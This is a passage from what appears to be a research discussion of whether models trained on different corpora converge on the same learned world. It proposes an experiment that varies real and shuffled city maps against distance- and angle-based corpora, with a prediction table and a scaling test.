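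All seven kinds of question depend only on the coordinates, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when corpora record different parts of a world. A fuller version would vary the world and the corpus separately. One set of models would learn the real map, and another a map with the same city names in random places. For each map, one corpus would mostly cover European cities through distance questions, and another would mostly cover Asian cities through angle questions. The two explanations predict opposite results for this version of the experiment.

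| Models compared | If the shared world drives similarity | If the corpus drives similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same map, different corpora | Alike | Different |
| Different maps, same kind of corpus | Different | Alike |

Researchers would have to score frequently and rarely mentioned cities separately and compare each model's answers with the true map. They could then increase the models' size and the amount of data while keeping each corpus's proportions fixed. If models trained on different corpora became accurate on rare cities, and as similar on them as two models that differ only in their random starting point, scale would be overcoming the corpus's implicit goal. If the similarity leveled off well below that, or the models agreed on wrong locations, the goal would still be determining what they learned.
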